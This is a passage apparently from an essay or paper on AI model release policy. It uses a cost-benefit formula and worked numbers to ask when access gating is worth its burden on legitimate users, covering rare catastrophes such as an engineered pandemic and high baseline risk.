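The formula adds up harm month by month, which suits fraud and routine hacking. For a catastrophe that would happen at most once, *h* is its monthly probability multiplied by the damage. The weighting of *f* then matters even more, because nearly all of that probability may come from a few highly capable people.

Large stakes can make even a poor gate look worthwhile. Suppose that under open release, the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people would at first be one in 100,000 each month. That is an average of 100 deaths a month. Even with a one-week leak and *f* = 1, a gate in case A would be worthwhile if its burden on legitimate users were less than the equivalent of about four lives a month. But this result depends almost entirely on the one-in-100,000 chance, which is a guess. If the true chance were a hundred times smaller, the burden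 would have to be less than the equivalent of one life every two years.

The formula also fails if catastrophe is likely. If open release carried a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe over all future months, a gate that removed a third of the risk in every month would lower that chance to 6.4 per cent, a reduction of nearly a third. But if the chance under open release were 99.3 per cent, the same gate would lower it only to 96.4 per cent. To get it below 50 per cent, the gate would have to remove about 86 per cent of the risk. No gate on a single developer's model could do that in case A, even if it never leaked, because someone else's equivalent would arrive too soon.
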